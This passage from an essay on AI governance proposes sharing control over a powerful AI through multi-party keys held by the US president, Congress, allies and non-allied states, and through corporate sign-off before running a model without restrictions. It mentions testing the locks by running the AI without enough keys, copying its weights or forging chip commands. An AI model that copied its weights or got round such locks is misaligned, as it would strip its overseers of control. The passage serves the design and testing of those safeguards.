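Control is most likely to be shared while the people directing the AI still need something from those who would share it. Forethought observes that the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips, and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips themselves. That leverage could disappear once the United States owns enough chips or learns to make its own. Britain's experience after the war suggests that a partner's right of consent won't last long once the partner is no longer needed. Allies that want a share of control should therefore ask for it before they deliver the chips.

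The keyholders would also have to owe their positions to different people. A plausible set of seven keys might give one to the American president, one to a person appointed by Congress, three to allied governments, and two to countries outside the alliance. Approving a plan would take five keys, including at least one from outside the alliance if the plan involved force against non-members. The American government would probably resist, since its president would lose the power to act alone. It would be more likely to accept if it feared that someone else might carry out a decisive sequence first, or that a future president might misuse the AI.

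The locks have to hold even against the people who run the machines. Before anyone relies on them, the keyholders' engineers should try to run the AI without enough keys, copy its weights and forge a command to the chips. If they succeed, the operators could ignore the keyholders' votes. This test is easier to pass with a task-limited AI, because it can wait for a signature between tasks.

Sharing control internationally, with China included, would address more of the danger, but each side would want a veto over its own punishment, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. The two sides may still be able to agree on something smaller, such as requiring joint consent before either switches off chips in a third country.

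A company could try shared control on a small scale without waiting for a treaty. It could require two executives and one outside evaluator to sign off before anyone runs its most capable model without the usual restrictions, and publish how often the evaluator refuses. A company that finds this too burdensome in ordinary times is unlikely to accept a stricter version when it is able to carry out a decisive sequence.
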